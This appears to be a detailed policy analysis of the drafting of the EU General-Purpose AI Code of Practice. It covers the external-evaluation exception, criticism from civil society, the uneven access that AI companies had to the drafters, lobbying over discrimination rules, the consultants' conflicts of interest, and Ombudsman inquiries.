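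The comparison fails for cyber offence because the new model is clearly better at finding flaws. The company therefore needs an outside evaluator for that risk, unless it searches for one and finds none. For chemical and biological risks, it may be able to show that the small general improvement makes no material difference, in which case it doesn't need an outside evaluator.

Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, gave a simpler version of the rule in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, saying that companies must use external evaluators if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market". The code's text is narrower because it lets a company compare its model only with one it knows in detail, in practice usually its own, so the company cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's closed model.

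However, a weakness of the exception is that a reference model already on the market before the Code did not have to pass any outside test. In principle, a company can compare two models that no independent evaluator has examined and conclude that neither needs examining. The company must justify its reasoning in its report on the model, so the AI Office can check it, but the company makes the first judgement.

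### Relief and disappointment among safety advocates

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, considered the Code "a major success". In his August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, he defended the exception for similar models with the example of a developer that releases a large model and two smaller ones together. If the developer proves the large one safe and protects the others in a similar way, it can concentrate its work where the risk is greatest.

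Campos expected the Code to help outside evaluators deal with companies. An evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back, so many ask for little and keep their concerns quiet. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office any available reports from evaluators, and the evaluators keep control over publication. He thought this would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, which seems right because the company still chooses and usually pays the evaluator. He mainly regretted the loss of strong whistleblower protection and the limited information that would reach the public.

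The Future Society was much more critical. It told Transformer that providers had got "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", since they identify the risks and set the thresholds for unacceptable ones. This describes the "similarly safe" exception fairly well, but it is too sweeping for the whole Code, which specifies four risks and makes outside testing the default.

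Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU policy at Pour Demain, objected that companies don't have to publish their model reports until after release. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. In that case, an outside evaluator's warning might reach the regulator when the model already has millions of users.

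In an article published a few hours before the final Code, the Future of Life Institute defended it against calls for delay but did not ask for stricter testing. Caroli and Uuk (2025) wrote in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the drafters had already "substantially weakened" the Code to meet industry's concerns. They found the continued protests hard to understand, because many companies had made similar promises at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practice.

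### Outside testing since the Code

The advocates would have had less need of a rule if companies had kept up outside testing voluntarily. The evidence since then is mixed, and much of it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety and was a party to the dispute. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published in the same month as the Code, found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities.

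OpenAI, a relatively open company, described how it tested GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the testers included British and American government institutes, and some testers had access to versions without the usual safeguards. But no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, while the Code treats about four weeks as appropriate. OpenAI also counted Microsoft's testing team as external, although Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders.

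In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers. But civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was not keeping its commitments in how it released new models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic retreated from earlier promises to pause development, and the index urges it to reverse this. So outside testing has lasted better at these two companies than the promise to pause. This limits what testing can achieve, because an evaluator's warning protects nobody if the company carries on regardless. The Code addresses this by barring signatories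 from releasing a model whose risks they have found unacceptable.

Whether they keep to that now depends on the AI Office. Bengio and Russell have since signed an open letter with several members of the European Parliament that asks the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed.

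## Whether AI companies had privileged access to the drafters

AI companies could meet separately with the chairs throughout the drafting. Civil society organisations got one such meeting, on 24 March 2025, six days before the last round of written comments closed. Some of the groups that had lost ground on fundamental rights thought this difference was partly why.

### How each group took part

All participants could attend the plenary sessions, join working groups and comment in writing. Providers could also attend workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which the European Commission scheduled for every drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. By then, other participants had only had the public consultation and the kick-off meeting.

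| | Providers | Civil society organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Plenaries and working groups | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Their own workshops with the chairs | In every round, from October 2024 | One, in March 2025 |

Most of what is known about the meetings comes from an investigation published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 organisations had no access to these workshops.

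In the large online meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they could react to a speaker only with emojis. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could pass before the AI Office had shared the document to be discussed.

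Voting on questions favours groups that can coordinate, but participants did not have a full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for one and did not get it. She wrote down the names on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Her organisation represents authors and was mainly concerned with copyright, but rights organisations attended the same kind of meeting. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that she spoke to the investigators.

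The Commission had said that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency" into the provider workshops, but the investigators' sources said participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. The missing minutes are harder to defend than the workshops themselves. Companies may speak more freely without their critics present, but they are unlikely to have revealed many trade secrets in front of competitors. A summary of the companies' requests would have let other participants respond in their next written comments.

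Short deadlines made matters worse for small organisations, and equal access to the chairs would not have solved that problem. The third draft arrived almost a month late and without notice, and many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process. An anonymous source at a non-profit working on AI governance said the big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

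### The case for separate workshops

Article 56 of the AI Act gives providers a bigger role in the drafting than it gives civil society. The Commission called providers the Code's "main addressees", since they would have to carry out its measures. They also know best how long a test takes or what a safeguard costs.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the groups that wanted a stricter Code, told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and gave providers direct access in return.

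Google thought the process put companies at a disadvantage. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the process as a whole, but the chairs did not decide by majority vote. In provider workshops, a company shared the chairs' attention with a few dozen others, compared with hundreds in the plenaries that rights organisations attended.

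BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had a better experience than ARTICLE 19. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) praises the chairs' openness and constructive approach throughout the process and thanks them for the civil society workshop. But BEUC acknowledged that there was little scope left for substantial changes. Van der Geest said the organisers had told participants the same at the workshop, and she concluded that the organisers saw civil society's input as "secondary at best".

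The Commission rejected the investigation's main conclusion. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. The Commission could not credibly deny this difference, though it could have argued that the Act justified it.

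### Whether access changed the text

The investigators' best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. In confidential papers sent to EU member states after the second draft, Google and Microsoft used identical words to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory list to the optional one. It was on the optional list in the third draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory took the wording as proof that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. The companies may have written the passage together or copied it from a third party, such as a trade association. Either way, two of the largest providers asked for this specific change before the chairs made it, so they did more than welcome it afterwards.

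But the order of events does not prove that the request caused the change. The chairs justified the change on the legal ground that discrimination was not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Google and Microsoft also argued that the Code went beyond the Act. That argument may have convinced the chairs, or they may have reached the same view on their own.

The political climate had also changed between the two drafts. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier. Drafters who wanted the Commission to accept the text had reason to shorten the mandatory list even if no company had asked them to.

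The papers also reveal little about the provider workshops, because the companies sent them to governments. Governments could have passed the companies' request to the chairs through the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Board's subgroup on GPAI met the chairs in the week of 20 January, the same week as a round of provider workshops. The companies could have repeated their request at those workshops or in written comments, which were open to everyone. If the written comments persuaded the chairs, the companies did not need privileged access.

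Companies had mixed success with their other requests. The second draft would have required them to do "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof, and the third draft reduced the requirement to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Providers also wanted outside testing to be purely optional, but the final text made it the default, with exceptions. Access to the chairs therefore did not guarantee success, though the companies may have lost on testing partly because they cared less about it. The anonymous source on AI governance said that the industry had fought much harder over copyright than over external evaluation.

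Lobbying therefore probably contributed to the change on discrimination, but the evidence does not show how much, or whether the workshops mattered.

### Signatures as leverage

Companies had influence even without meetings, because the Code was voluntary and the Commission wanted them to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati argued in June 2025 that some people in the EU had made big technology companies' signatures the "currency" of the Code's success. A company could then threaten not to sign unless the text was weakened.

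A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without AI companies' signatures, so the drafters would concede just enough to get them. Meta's behaviour fits this account. Its top lobbyist said in early 2025, months before the text was final, that the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation.

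Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it realised. Even without signatures, the Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that would make the code the official way of assessing compliance. They also expected American courts to treat a company's failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence, though that prediction is speculative. A more persuasive point is that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google, for example, first said it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

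But the Commission also had a practical reason to want signatures, because its small AI Office can supervise companies more easily if they follow a common text. Concessions made sense if they won signatures, but Meta still did not sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati also made the more serious accusation that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They did not say how they knew this. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which followed the drafting closely but also wanted a stricter Code. Regnier's denial came about two months earlier, so it does not address the claim. If the claim is true, it matters more than the provider workshops, because there was no further round of written comments after March and the companies could have objected to particular sentences that nobody else outside the drafting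 had seen.

### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the process on 2 April 2025, objecting to industry's influence and the lack of guarantees for the right to information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). The organisation had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the third draft did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the proven dangers that AI poses to access to reliable information.

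Other groups had similar doubts but stayed. One representative told the investigators that the Commission could use their participation to "rubber stamp" the Code, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left. Civil society's presence helped the Commission present the Code as the work of many stakeholders, so withdrawing was one of the few ways these groups could put pressure on it. A company's refusal to sign put more pressure on the Commission, which could finish the Code without Reporters Without Borders, but a Code that no major developer signed would have looked like a failure.

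The organisation also gave up little influence over the text, because written comments had closed three days before it left. It could then make its criticism public just as the chairs began work on the final version.

### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the arrangement to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not responded to their concerns about conflicts of interest.

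All three had links to providers:

- **Wavestone** had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant Copilot in French companies, and received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award while it was supporting the AI Office.
- **Intellera** belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

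According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission's tender ruled out conflicting interests that could harm how the contract was performed. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy-related contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said they organised meetings, collected questions, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because the chairs had hundreds of submissions to read in a few weeks and a poor summary could lead them to miss an argument. There is no evidence that the consultants distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such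 ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be problematic from a democratic point of view.

No outcome of the complaint is public. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in spring 2026. None was about the consultants.

### The inquiry into energy reporting

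Another complaint did lead to an inquiry. It concerned the finished Code and raised the question of who can correct it if it departs from the Act. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume. According to the Green Software Foundation, which works to reduce the environmental impact of software, the Code exempts providers if they lack critical information from their computing or hardware supplier. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption violates the law and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

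Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to explain that position and to say how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

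She has since closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 8 October 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so this leaves the exemption in place.

The dispute over access matters more if the Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, because it then can't reject a flawed clause without rejecting everything else. Participants therefore had their best chance to fix a clause while the chairs were still writing, when companies had more opportunities to speak to them.

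### The request for documents

In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked the Commission for records showing which civil society groups took part and what they contributed. His correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests for EU documents. The Commission has 15 working days to answer such requests, but by his count it took about 39 to reply substantively, and then asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. He objected that the limit was too low for research and had no specific basis in EU law.

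The correspondence shows that the Commission held a list of all participants and five sets of workshop minutes, although it does not say which workshops the minutes cover. It also gives approximate numbers of feedback forms:

| Draft | General forms | Separate forms for Working Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | None listed |
| Second | 229 | 150 |
| Third | 158 | 107 |

The fall of more than half in responses to the general forms may overstate the drop in participation, because the second and third rounds also had separate forms for Working Group 2, which dealt with risk assessment. Other working groups may also have had their own forms, which Carvalho's request would not have covered because it focused on safety. Adding the columns together would not give the number of participants, because one organisation could have filled in several forms.

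The contents of the forms would be more useful than their number because they could show whether anyone besides the companies asked for discrimination to become optional. The minutes of the provider workshops could show whether Google and Microsoft raised this with the chairs in person. The Commission has since sent Carvalho three more replies with attachments.
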